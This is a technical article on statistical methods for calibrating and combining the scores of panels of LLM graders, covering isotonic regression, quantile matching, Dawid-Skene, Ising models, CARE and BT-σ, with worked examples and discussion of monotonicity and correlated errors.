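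Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested a version that updates after every new label. They used GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as graders, and five datasets that people had scored on five-point scales. On held-out outputs, the conversion reduced the median absolute error from about 0.77 of a grade to 0.53, and raised exact agreement with people from about 42% to 55%. It ranked first of 17 methods overall, though it won only seven of its 16 head-to-head comparisons and tied the rest.

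Quantile matching had the clearest lead in matching the overall distribution of human scores, partly because it minimises the same distance that the paper uses to compare the distributions. The paper also cites a larger comparison by Inoshita and colleagues, in which isotonic regression matched the human distribution best.

Quantile matching uses the distributions of grades and labels but ignores which grade goes with which label, so even a grader who picked grades at random would end up with scores distributed like the human labels. If grades and labels follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ and the labels have variance σ², the mean squared error is 2(1 − ρ)σ² for quantile matching and (1 − ρ²)σ² for the best prediction of each label from its grade. At ρ = 0.5, these are σ² and 0.75σ², so quantile matching does no better than giving every output the average label.

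The graders that Subasic and colleagues tested had a median rank correlation of only 0.49 with people, yet quantile matching came within 0.01 of the lowest absolute error of any method. The normal model may therefore overstate how much accuracy quantile matching loses on real five-point grades. Quantile matching suits questions about a whole set of outputs, such as what share people would grade 2 or lower. To score a particular output, the evaluator should also use data on which human grade goes with which grader score.

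### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression uses the pairing. It finds the non-decreasing function g that minimises the sum of (label − g(grade))² over the labelled outputs. The usual way to calculate it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the evaluator has equal numbers of labelled outputs at each of a grader's five grades:

| Raw grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
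|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reference label | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Isotonic fit | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

1. Start from the lowest grade. The step from 1.5 to 2.6 goes up, so leave it alone.
2. The step from 2.6 to 2.2 goes down. Replace both values with their average, 2.4.
3. Look back. The new value is above 1.5, so the lower grades are still in order.
4. Continue upwards. Both 3.8 and 4.5 are higher than the value before them, so the fit is finished.

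Looking back matters because pooling lowers the left-hand value, which can then fall below the value for the grade before it. If the mean label for grade 1 had been 2.5, the pooled 2.4 would have been below it, and all three grades would have become 2.43. When the counts are unequal, the average is weighted by the number of labels, so thirty labels at grade 2 and ten at grade 3 would give a pooled value of 2.5.

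Averaging works best because the squared error grows as each fitted value moves away from its grade's own mean. The means of 2.6 and 2.2 are out of order, so the best ordered fit gives both grades the same value, and their weighted average is the value with the smallest total error. Pooling also leaves the overall mean unchanged, at 2.92 in this example, so the converted scores on the labelled outputs have the same average as the labels.

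The drop from 2.6 to 2.2 may be chance. If labels for the same grade have a standard deviation of 1, the drop is 1.3 standard errors with 20 labels per grade, and the pooled value is probably closer to the truth than either mean. With 200 labels per grade, the drop would be 4 standard errors. That would be strong evidence that items the grader scores 3 are worse than items it scores 2, and the evaluator should look for the cause instead of pooling the two grades.

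Isotonic regression averages the reference labels, so they must be on an interval scale. If the labels are only ordinal, the evaluator can choose a grade and code each label as 1 if it reaches that grade and 0 otherwise. The fitted value is then the estimated probability that an output's label reaches the chosen grade.

### Combining the converted scores

A monotone rule stays monotone after scores are converted, as long as each grader's conversion function is fixed and non-decreasing. If a grader raises a score, the converted score rises or stays the same, so the combined score cannot fall. In symbols, if the rule F and all the conversion functions gᵢ are monotone, so is F(g₁(x₁), …, gₙ(xₙ)).

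After conversion, a unanimous raw score of 3 may no longer give a 3. Swapping two graders' raw scores may also change the result, because each grader has a different conversion.

Flat stretches also create ties. In the worked example, raising the grade from 2 to 3 doesn't change the combined score. The evaluator can order tied outputs by the mean of their raw scores. The ranking stays monotone because raising a raw score never lowers the combined score or the mean.

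A non-decreasing conversion can reverse a panel's ranking even though it cannot reverse any single grader's. Suppose the grader in the example scores two outputs 1 and 3, and a second grader, whose scores already match the labels, gives them 4 and 3. The second output has the higher raw mean (3 against 2.5), but the first has the higher mean after conversion (2.75 against 2.7). Calibration can therefore improve a panel's ranking, even though Subasic and colleagues found that it left the rank correlation between single graders and people unchanged.

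Even if every grader is calibrated, their combined score may not be. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and two graders with independent errors each give an output a converted score of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance that it is good. The mean is also 0.8, but by Bayes' rule the odds that the output is good are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. If the combined score has to be calibrated too, the evaluator can fit another isotonic function from combined scores to labels, which keeps the whole procedure monotone.

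### Why isotonic scores bunch together

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) studied ten language models at a South African public hospital. Three graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four criteria: the diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and patient safety. The graders were about one point stricter than panels of two specialists. The researchers used isotonic regression to convert the graders' scores to the specialists' scale, fitting a separate function for each grader and criterion, 12 in all, on 330 diagnoses that the specialists had scored. They then averaged the three converted scores.

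Calibration raised the scores and brought them closer together. On a composite of three criteria, GPT-5.1 went from 3.35 to 4.01 and the hospital's ward diagnoses from 2.50 to 3.57, so the gap between them shrank from 0.85 to 0.44 points. The spread from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%. On another composite, which included reasoning, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was ahead of GPT-5 Mini by 0.01 before calibration and behind by 0.02 after. These differences are negligible, but they show that the ranking of averages can change even when every conversion preserves the order of the scores it converts.

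Bassett and colleagues attribute the compression to the scale's upper limit, because calibration raised the scores but could not take them above 5. Imperfect graders cause the same compression even without a ceiling. Isotonic regression predicts the average label for each grade, and under the normal model the standard deviation of these predictions is ρ times that of the labels. For diagnoses, the rank correlation between the graders' combined score and the specialists' was 0.68, which would reduce the spread by about a third. The converted gap between two systems may therefore be smaller than the gap the specialists would have found by scoring everything.

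Compression is a greater problem for counting dangerous outputs. Before calibration, between 10% and 23% of cases had a composite score below 2, depending on who made the diagnosis. After calibration, at most 2% fell below 2.5. The fitted functions replace a low grade with the average label for that grade, which is rarely very low, so even the worst cases rarely get a very low score. An evaluator interested in the worst cases should instead fit the probability that the specialists would give a safety score of 2 or less.

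Calibration also reproduces any leniency in the labels, so it cannot show whether the specialists were too generous or the models too strict. A second group of specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses, and their diagnosis scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the first group's, so the labels were noisy too.

### How many labels the fit needs

Isotonic regression on a five-point grade estimates at most five values, but some grades may be rare. If a grader gave only three labelled outputs a 5, and all three were good, the fitted chance that an output graded 5 is good would be 100%. Even if the true rate were only 37%, all three would be good 5% of the time. The evaluator can merge rare grades with their neighbours or choose a smoother curve with fewer parameters.

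Li warns against isotonic regression when there are few distinct scores, because it memorises the labels. The study covered four benchmarks in which panels of 38 to 174 graders chose between two responses. Li combined the votes into a probability that one response was better, then fitted several kinds of calibration curve to it. Isotonic regression reached a log loss of 0.001, which Li treats as a sign of overfitting.

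Another possible explanation is that nearly all the correct answers had the same label, since a constant prediction would then be almost perfect. The study capped probabilities at 0.999, so the lowest possible loss is 0.001, and its standard procedure measured the loss on outputs not used in the fit, where memorisation should make it worse. In a related test, another calibration curve raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, although it could use only the combined probability. Such an imbalance in the labels could explain both results. The same doubt applies to the study's main finding, that calibrating the full panel gave a lower loss than calibrating the five most accurate graders (0.016 against 0.019 on one benchmark).

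For most uses, Li recommends beta calibration, which converts a probability p to σ(a log p + b log(1 − p) + c), where σ is the logistic function. The slope of the expression in brackets is a/p − b/(1 − p), so the curve rises everywhere only if a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 and they are not both zero. Evaluators who need a monotone rule should impose these limits when fitting it. Li suggests Platt scaling as a fallback. It fits a logistic curve with only a slope and an intercept, and is monotone whenever the slope is positive.

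A few hundred labels may be enough if the task is uniform. When Subasic and colleagues increased the labels from 10% to 100% of those available, the error of the methods that fit all the labels at once fell by only 4.3%. Stopping their continuously updated methods after 200 labels typically left the error 5% to 6% above its lowest point. But no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each task has a different rubric. A grader may be harsh on one rubric and lenient on another, and a single function can only average the two.

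### Response length and new systems

Using one function per grader also fails if the grader favours long responses, because a 4 for a short response may then be better evidence of quality than a 4 for a long one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) offers two versions of isotonic calibration. The one-stage version uses only the grader's score, and the two-stage version can also use features such as length.

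A two-stage fit can combine the grader's score and the response's length into an index, then apply isotonic regression to the index. The final score never falls as the index rises, but whether it can fall as the grader's score rises depends on the first stage. If the index is the grader's score minus a penalty for length, it always rises with the score for responses of the same length. A more flexible first stage may not have this property. For example, if long responses with top scores are often padded in the data, the first stage might give long responses an index of 3.4 for a score of 4 and 3.2 for a score of 5. Raising the grader's score from 4 to 5 would then lower the index and could lower the final score. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring the index to rise with the grader's score at every length, or test for it by raising each grader's score in the data by one step and checking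 that no final score falls.

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five system configurations, one of them deliberately unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the results show how well a cheap grader can stand in for GPT-5, which may not agree with people. With labels for 5% of the sample, the method ordered 99% of system pairs correctly. The average over all label budgets and sample sizes was 94%.

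Calibration made a larger difference to the error bars. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, because they measured random variation around the wrong average. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the fitted function contained the true value about 95% of the time. With 5% of the sample labelled, that uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance, so grading more outputs without labelling them would have added little precision.

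A function fitted on one system's outputs may not suit another's. Landesberg and Narayan check this by labelling a small sample from each new system and testing whether the labels differ on average from the converted scores. The function passed for three other configurations but failed for the unhelpful one, where the labels averaged 0.31 lower than the converted scores. When a system fails, they recommend refitting the function with labels from that system or not reporting its absolute score. If the differences have a standard deviation of one grade, 100 labels estimate their average to within about 0.2 of a grade. Passing supports the system's average score but not its individual scores, because overestimates for long responses can cancel underestimates for short ones.

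## Weighting graders without correct labels

An evaluator with no reference labels can still estimate how accurate each grader is from how often the graders agree, provided that their errors are independent. Suppose each grader votes pass or fail and is right equally often on good and bad outputs. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the rate a₁₂ at which they agree satisfies

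2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

With two graders there is one equation for two unknown accuracies. With three graders there are three equations for three unknowns, and

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose graders A, B and C vote on 100 outputs. A and B agree on 74 of them, A and C on 58, and B and C on 56. For A, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.9. In the same way, B's accuracy is 0.8 and C's is 0.6.

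### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene published the standard method for larger panels in 1979. Their model gives each grader a table of the probabilities that they will assign each grade, given the true grade. It assumes that a grader's table is the same for every output, and that the graders' errors are independent once the true grade is fixed. The evaluator alternates between estimating the tables and estimating the true grades, using expectation-maximisation (EM).

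The simplest version has two grades, one accuracy per grader and equal numbers of good and bad outputs. The votes of A, B and C on the 100 outputs fall into four patterns:

| Votes | Outputs | Chance that the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| A against B and C | 12 | 66% | 40% |
| B against A and C | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| C against A and B | 30 | 95% | 96% |

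1. Start by treating the majority as right. A then has 12 errors, B has 14 and C has 30, so their accuracies are 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70.
2. Use these accuracies in Bayes' rule. When A stands alone, the odds in favour of B and C are (0.86/0.14) × (0.70/0.30) ÷ (0.88/0.12) = 1.95, or a 66% chance.
3. Estimate the accuracies again, using these chances as fractions of a correct vote. A now gets credit for 34% of a correct vote on each output where A stands alone. The accuracies become 0.865, 0.837 and 0.633.
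4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. In this example they settle slowly at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

A's log-odds weight is then 2.20, while B's and C's add up to 1.79, so the final verdict always matches A's. If the model is right, it is correct 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the majority vote.

That gain is small compared with the uncertainty about the accuracies. If B and C had agreed on 53 outputs instead of 56, the formula would have given A an accuracy above 100%. The standard error of A's accuracy is roughly 15 percentage points with 100 outputs and 5 with 1,000. The full model needs even more data, because each grader's table has 20 free probabilities on a five-point scale.

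In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024) applied the method to up to ten language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method was more accurate than majority voting on all three tasks: detecting hallucinations in dialogue, checking answers to trick questions and predicting people's preferences between chatbot responses. But for two of the tasks they first used a few labelled examples to remove graders that did no better than chance, so the test does not show how well the method works with bad graders.

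The paper's own method adds a small language model that reads each output and supplies a starting probability for Bayes' rule. One version also lets a grader's accuracy vary with the text. A penalty on high estimated accuracies limits the influence of overconfident graders. The method had the highest accuracy on most tasks.

Other tests have had mixed results. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on six classification and preference datasets, and Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote on three of them. On two datasets about the safety and helpfulness of responses, Dawid-Skene's accuracy was about 55%, compared with 70% for the majority vote. In the tests by Balasubramanian and colleagues, weights calculated by assuming independence raised accuracy from 56.1% to 73.7% for summaries, but only from 80.4% to 82.0% for relevance, and not at all for toxicity. Learned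 weights can therefore help a great deal when some graders are poor, but can also do much worse than equal weights.

### The mirror solution

The formula for A's accuracy has a second solution. Since (2p − 1)² is 0.64, 2p − 1 could be −0.8 instead of 0.8. The accuracies of A, B and C would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Both sets predict the same votes, because two graders who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. But the second set reverses every verdict, so an output that is probably good under the first set is probably bad under the second.

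Both solutions fit any number of votes equally well, so collecting more votes does not help to choose between them. The EM procedure reaches one or the other depending on where it starts. Starting from the majority verdicts means assuming that the graders are better than chance on the whole, and it leads to the solution in which they are mostly right.

A few labels can replace this assumption. If the combined verdicts are right either 90% or 10% of the time, the evaluator can check five of them against reference labels and see whether most are right. This check picks the wrong solution less than 1% of the time. With five grades, there are 120 equivalent solutions instead of two, one for each way of assigning the grades to the five groups of outputs that the model finds. The evaluator then needs labels from every group, or an assumption about how the grades correspond to quality.

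Even when the evaluator has chosen the right solution, errors that graders share remain a problem. If most graders rate fluent nonsense highly, the method will treat a grader who detects it as the one making mistakes.

### Ordering the graders instead of modelling them

Dawid-Skene also assumes that a grader is equally accurate on easy and hard outputs with the same true grade. The permutation-based model of Shah and colleagues drops this assumption. Each grader has a separate probability of being right on each output, and the model only restricts how these probabilities are ordered:

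- If one grader is better than another, the better grader is at least as likely to be right on every output.
- If one output is easier than another, every grader is at least as likely to be right on the easier one.
- Every probability is at least one half.

For example, three graders might have these probabilities of being right:

| | Easy output | Medium output | Hard output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best grader | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
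| Middle grader | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Worst grader | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Under Dawid-Skene, all the numbers in a row would be the same. The permutation-based model has no formula for how accuracy falls with difficulty, and it can be used without knowing the two orderings in advance. It still assumes only two possible grades, independent errors and equal accuracy on good and bad outputs. It also excludes specialists, because no single ordering of the graders is correct if one is better at judging code and another at judging legal advice.

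Shah and colleagues first analyse a least-squares estimator. It codes the votes as +1 and −1 and searches over all verdicts and orderings for the table of probabilities that best predicts the votes. For fixed verdicts and a fixed pair of orderings, this is isotonic regression along both the rows and the columns. But the number of orderings is enormous, and they know of no efficient way to find the best one.

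They therefore propose a simpler method, OBI-WAN, which looks for a good subset of the graders and takes their majority vote. It randomly splits the outputs in half and ranks the graders on each half by how strongly their votes follow the main pattern of agreement. It then applies each ranking to the other half, so that the same votes don't determine both the ranking and the verdicts. It keeps only the top-ranked graders, choosing the number that produces a clearly lopsided vote on the most outputs.

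To measure how much accuracy the model loses by being more general, Shah and colleagues weight each wrong verdict by how much better than chance the graders are on that output. A mistake on an output where everyone guesses therefore adds nothing to the error. If n graders all vote on d outputs, even a method that knows every probability has an error of order 1/n in the worst case. The least-squares fit is within a factor of log²d of that limit. In theory, then, dropping Dawid-Skene's assumption adds little error, though log²d is already 48 for 1,000 outputs.

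The full model weakens the error guarantee more for a method that can be computed. OBI-WAN's error bound falls roughly as 1/n if each grader's advantage over chance shrinks by the same proportion on harder outputs, but only as 1/√n under the full model. Halving the bound under the full model takes four times as many graders.

In simulations where about √n graders were right 90% of the time and the rest guessed, OBI-WAN had a much lower error than a leading version of Dawid-Skene. But with fewer than about 200 graders or outputs, it did worse than earlier methods. Its formula can't be applied to a panel of ten graders voting on 1,000 outputs, because it would require a subset of at least 28. For panels of language models, the useful idea is that an evaluator can drop weak graders and count the others equally, without estimating exact accuracies.

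### Ranking systems with two grades or more

Evaluators often want to rank the systems that produced the outputs instead of judging each output. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, ask when this is possible without correct labels, assuming unlimited data. They assume that a grader makes the same kinds of errors on every system, and that a better output is less likely to get the lowest grade. They do not assume that different graders' errors are independent.

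With two grades, the ranking can be recovered from a single grader. If a grader passes a share α of good outputs and a share φ of bad ones, a system with a share π of good outputs has a pass rate of

φ + π(α − φ).

The pass rate rises with π whenever α is greater than φ, so the system with the higher pass rate is better, but we can't tell by how much. Pass rates of 60% and 70% could mean that 57% and 71% of the outputs are good (α = 0.9, φ = 0.2), or 33% and 67% (α = 0.8, φ = 0.5). If each grader is consistent on every system except itself, two graders and at least four systems are enough to recover the ranking.

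With three or more grades, the ranking may be impossible to recover. Suppose a grader gives two systems these grades:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | True mean if the grader is always right | True mean if the grader gives half of all bad outputs a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 5% | 60% | 35% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| System Y | 15% | 30% | 55% | 2.4 | 2.1 |

In the second case, 30% of Y's outputs are bad, and half of them receive a 3. X is less affected because only 10% of its outputs are bad. The grades fit both cases equally well, but Y is better in the first and X in the second. Merging the grades into pass and fail does not always solve the problem. If bad outputs pass more often than mediocre ones, a system with more bad outputs will have more false passes, so the grader no longer makes the same errors on every system.

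This result concerns what the evaluator can learn from how often each grader gives each grade to each system. Dawid-Skene also uses which graders agree on the same output, so it can distinguish the two cases, but only if the graders' errors are independent.

Vossler and colleagues recommend making Bayesian estimates from explicit assumptions about the graders' errors, then checking whether the ranking changes under different assumptions. In some of their tests, the resulting intervals contained the true value about 30% more often than those from existing methods. If the ranking depends on an assumption that the evaluator cannot defend, the evaluator needs correct labels.

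### What a panel with shared errors is worth

Shared errors are especially harmful to methods that infer reliability from agreement. Suppose A and B always give the same vote and are right 70% of the time, while C is independent of them and right 90% of the time. A and B each agree with C on 66% of outputs. From these agreement rates, the formula for three graders estimates the accuracy of A and B at 100% and that of C at 66%, so the most accurate grader gets the lowest weight.

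The effective panel size shows how much precision shared errors remove from an average. Suppose N graders' errors each have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation γ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)γσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)γ] / N.

With N_eff independent graders, the variance would be σ²/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives

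N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)γ).

| Graders | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective size at γ = 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Effective size at γ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, three graders provide as much information as one and a half independent ones, and no number of graders provides more than two would. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces the formula behind these figures to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, and notes that it gives an exact ratio of variances for raw errors only if all the graders' errors have the same variance.

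Measured correlations between language models vary widely. Kohli found an average of 0.39 among nine models, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. For the ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the effective size was 3.4 on one set of response pairs and 2.9 on another, which implies correlations of about 0.22 and 0.27. Across 68 panels with at least five graders, the average correlation was between 0.13 and 0.28. Acharya and colleagues report correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 for the indicators of grader error they use, so 0.5 is plausible for some panels.

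These correlations also affect statistical tests. If ten graders each vote on 100 response pairs, treating the votes as 1,000 independent observations makes the results look too certain. With a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error of the panel's average accuracy is about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the votes were independent. The evaluator can avoid this problem by treating each pair, with all ten of its votes, as one observation.

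Graders' errors can be correlated just because some outputs are harder than others, even if the graders share no misconceptions. Suppose half the outputs are easy and half are hard, and every grader is wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Over all outputs, the errors have a correlation of 0.21, so the formula limits the effective panel size to 4.7. Yet a majority vote keeps improving as the panel grows, because each grader is right more than half the time even on hard outputs. One grader is right 75% of the time, a majority of nine is right 81% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% for very large panels.

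The permutation-based model allows for this kind of correlation, because accuracy can vary with difficulty. It does not allow for outputs on which most graders are wrong, and on those a larger panel makes a majority vote worse. Such outputs exist in Kohli's results, where all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. About half of these shared mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, so they had a common direction. An evaluator should therefore check how often the whole panel is wrong, as well as the average correlation.

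### Modelling dependence between pairs of graders

The Ising models that Balasubramanian and colleagues use can correct for copies and near-copies by estimating how strongly each pair of graders tends to vote together. Suppose two graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both are then right on 72% of outputs and both wrong on 12%. If good and bad outputs are equally common, an output that both graders pass has odds of 72 to 12, or 6 to 1, of being good. A pass from one grader alone gives odds of 4 to 1, so the second pass adds some evidence, but much less than the first. Treating the errors as independent would give 16 to 1.

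Write Jᵢ = 1 if grader i passes the output and 0 otherwise. For each class of outputs, good or bad, the model makes the log-probability of a set of votes equal to

a constant + Σᵢ hᵢJᵢ + Σ_{i<k} WᵢₖJᵢJₖ.

The number hᵢ describes grader i's tendency to pass outputs of that class, and the coupling Wᵢₖ describes how strongly graders i and k tend to pass the same ones. Subtracting the expression for bad outputs from the one for good outputs, and adding the prior log-odds, gives the log-odds that the output is good. If the couplings are the same in both classes, the terms in JᵢJₖ cancel and the best rule is a weighted vote, although the weights differ from those for independent errors. In the example with two graders, each grader's share of the log-odds falls from 1.39 to 0.90.

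If the couplings differ between good and bad outputs, the products remain:

log-odds that the output is good = b + Σᵢ aᵢJᵢ + Σ_{i<k} bᵢₖJᵢJₖ.

The rule is now quadratic in the votes. When grader i changes from fail to pass, the log-odds change by aᵢ plus the sum of bᵢₖ over the other graders who passed the output. The rule is therefore monotone only if aᵢ is at least as large as the total size of grader i's negative bᵢₖ terms. An evaluator can check this for each grader after fitting the model.

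The rule described earlier, which accepts lopsided votes, fails this condition. Every grader in that example beats chance, but if half of all outputs are good, a rule that assumes independence is wrong on 10% of outputs, while the best rule's error approaches zero as the panel grows. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove a result for a more extreme case, in which each grader passes exactly half of the good outputs and half of the bad. A single vote is then worthless, and so is any rule that assumes independence. But if nearly all the graders vote the same way on good outputs and split evenly on bad ones, a rule that accepts lopsided votes is almost always right with a large panel.

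This result is harder to use without labels. The votes can show two groups of outputs, one with lopsided votes and one with even splits, but they cannot show whether the lopsided group contains the good outputs or the easy ones, both good and bad. A small labelled sample from each group would settle the question.

Couplings that differ between classes also require more data. Ten graders have 45 pairs, so the evaluator must estimate 90 couplings instead of 45. On the summary dataset, which had only 1,000 examples for fitting, separate couplings slightly reduced accuracy, even though the fitted couplings were 3.75 times as strong overall on good outputs as on bad ones. Shared couplings are the better starting point because they achieve most of the improvement and make the rule easier to keep monotone.

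Choosing graders from different developers can reduce the dependence between them. For summaries, the average coupling was 0.32 between Anthropic's models and 0.11 between models from different developers. But for relevance, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38, so a mixed panel would have been almost as dependent as one from a single developer.

### Separating quality from length and style

Zhao, Shin and colleagues propose CARE, a method that treats graders' shared errors as the result of hidden influences, called confounders. If several graders reward length, for example, their scores rise together on long outputs whether or not those outputs are good. CARE tries to separate a hidden quality factor from these confounders using only the scores.

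The version for graded scores, CARE-SVD, assumes that the scores follow a joint normal distribution. It starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of graders' scores is related when the other scores are held fixed. It splits this matrix into a part with few non-zero entries, which captures direct links between particular graders, and a part that a few hidden factors can explain. The method treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each grader by how strongly that factor affects their scores.

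The other version, CARE-Tensor, models outputs as a mixture of four groups, defined by whether the output is good or bad and whether the confounder is present. It divides the graders into three sets so that errors in one set are approximately independent of errors in the others. It then uses patterns across all three sets to estimate each group's typical scores, and applies Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an output is good.

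Neither version can determine from the scores alone which hidden factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation and that confounders are weaker or affect fewer graders. If length affects the whole panel more strongly than quality does, the method will return a measure of length. They suggest guarding against this by using a small set of outputs with human ratings or by choosing the factor that affects the graders most evenly, but the second option fails if all the graders give higher scores to long outputs.

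They tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the six datasets with graded scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest average error. The largest error reduction they highlight, 26.8%, is relative to the majority vote on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot responses. The majority vote is a weak rule for graded scores, and the plain mean did much better on that dataset. CARE-SVD's error was 9% lower than the mean's on UltraFeedback and 5% to 33% lower across the six datasets. It was 3% to 25% lower than the error of the best competing method on each dataset.

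CARE-Tensor beat every competing method on five of the six classification and preference datasets and came within half a point of the best on the sixth. CARE-SVD beat all the competing methods on only two and did worse than a majority vote on three, so the choice of version matters.

The evidence that CARE isolates length is weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. One of the confounders had a correlation of 0.49 with length in a set of peer reviews, but the correlation was only 0.12 in a set of responses rated for safety. In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues used responses that other researchers had altered by adding emojis or formatting without changing the content. These additions moved the combined score by an average of 0.38 points under CARE-SVD and 0.51 under the mean. Fake citations moved it by 0.23 and 0.33 respectively. CARE reduced the effect of these superficial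 changes by a little over a quarter.

Correcting for a confounder can also make a rule non-monotone. Suppose graders typically give 2 to short bad outputs, 4 to short good ones, 5 to long bad ones and 7 to long good ones. If the scores vary little within each group, a 4 is strong evidence of a good output and a 5 is strong evidence of a bad one. CARE-Tensor's calculation can reproduce this reversal. If the evaluator knows that length is the confounder, measuring it directly is better, because a higher score is still evidence of higher quality among outputs of the same length.

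### Learning reliability from pairwise comparisons

When graders compare pairs of outputs instead of scoring them, their consistency provides another clue to their reliability. The usual Bradley-Terry model gives each output i a strength sᵢ, and the chance that a grader prefers i to j rises with sᵢ − sⱼ. The method BT-σ, from Qian, Sun and colleagues, in *Who can we trust?*, adds a number for each grader that measures how well the grader distinguishes between strong and weak outputs. If we call this number dₖ for grader k, the chance of preferring i to j can be written as

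1 / (1 + exp(−dₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

For two outputs whose strengths differ by 1, a grader with d = 2 prefers the stronger one 88% of the time, and a grader with d = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The method estimates the outputs' strengths and the graders' d values together. A grader whose choices fit the common ranking gets a high d and more influence on that ranking.

On datasets for evaluating generated text, Qian and colleagues found that BT-σ consistently did better than averaging methods. The number it estimated for each grader also correlated strongly with how rarely that grader's preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But a grader who always prefers the longer response never forms a cycle either. BT-σ can detect erratic graders, but if most of the panel shares a preference for length, it will give the most weight to the graders who apply it most consistently.

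The mirror solution appears here too, because reversing the sign of every strength and every dₖ leaves all probabilities unchanged. Requiring every dₖ to be positive rules it out, but this assumes that no grader is worse than chance.

### Keeping the learned rules monotone

All these methods estimate weights from the same votes they later combine, which can break monotonicity even when every weight is positive. If grader A changes one vote from fail to pass, A may agree less often with the other graders and lose weight on every output. Another output that A already passed could then get a lower combined score. The evaluator can prevent this by estimating the weights on one batch of outputs and keeping them fixed for later batches.

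With fixed weights, whether the rule is monotone depends on the method:

| Method | Final rule | Is it monotone? |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene, two grades | Weighted vote | Yes, if every grader passes good outputs at least as often as bad ones |
| Dawid-Skene, more grades | Bayes' rule with a table for each grader | Only if higher grades are always stronger evidence of quality |
| Permutation-based model (OBI-WAN) | Majority vote of selected graders | Yes |
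| Ranking systems by pass rate | Share of outputs passed | Yes |
| Ising model, shared couplings | Weighted vote | Yes, if no weight is negative |
| Ising model, separate couplings | Quadratic in the votes | Only if each grader's own term outweighs the negative products |
| CARE-SVD | Weighted sum of scores | Yes, if no weight is negative |
| CARE-Tensor | Bayes' rule with four groups | Not in general |
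| BT-σ | Fitted strengths | Yes, if every dₖ is positive |

BT-σ is monotone if an output never falls relative to any other when a grader changes a comparison in that output's favour. Sun and colleagues' method is monotone under the same condition as Dawid-Skene with two grades, because changing a vote doesn't change the output's text.

A negative weight from one of these methods deserves more suspicion than one estimated from labels. The grader may be worse than chance, or it may be the only one that doesn't share the panel's mistake. The evaluator should check some of that grader's disagreements with the panel against reference labels before reversing the votes or removing the grader.

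## Learning a monotone rule from labelled examples

An evaluator who has reference labels for a few hundred outputs can fit the whole rule to them instead of inferring weights from how often the graders agree. The most general way to keep such a rule monotone is to extend isotonic regression from one grader's grades to a panel's combinations of grades. The regression gives each combination its own value and minimizes the squared error under the constraint that raising a grade never lowers the value.

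The monotone requirement constrains the order of two score combinations only when the graders do not disagree about which is higher. They disagree about 4, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 5, because the first grader's score is higher in the first combination and the second grader's is higher in the second. Which combination gets the higher value then depends only on the labels.

### What the constraint changes

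Suppose two graders use a three-point scale, and the evaluator has ten labelled outputs for every combination of scores except one, which never occurred. The table shows the mean reference label for each combination, with the isotonic value after an arrow where it differs.

| | Grader 2 gives 1 | Grader 2 gives 2 | Grader 2 gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 gives 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 → 2.83 |
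| Grader 1 gives 2 | 2.2 | 2.9 → 2.83 | 2.5 → 2.83 |
| Grader 1 gives 3 | no labels → 2.2 to 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

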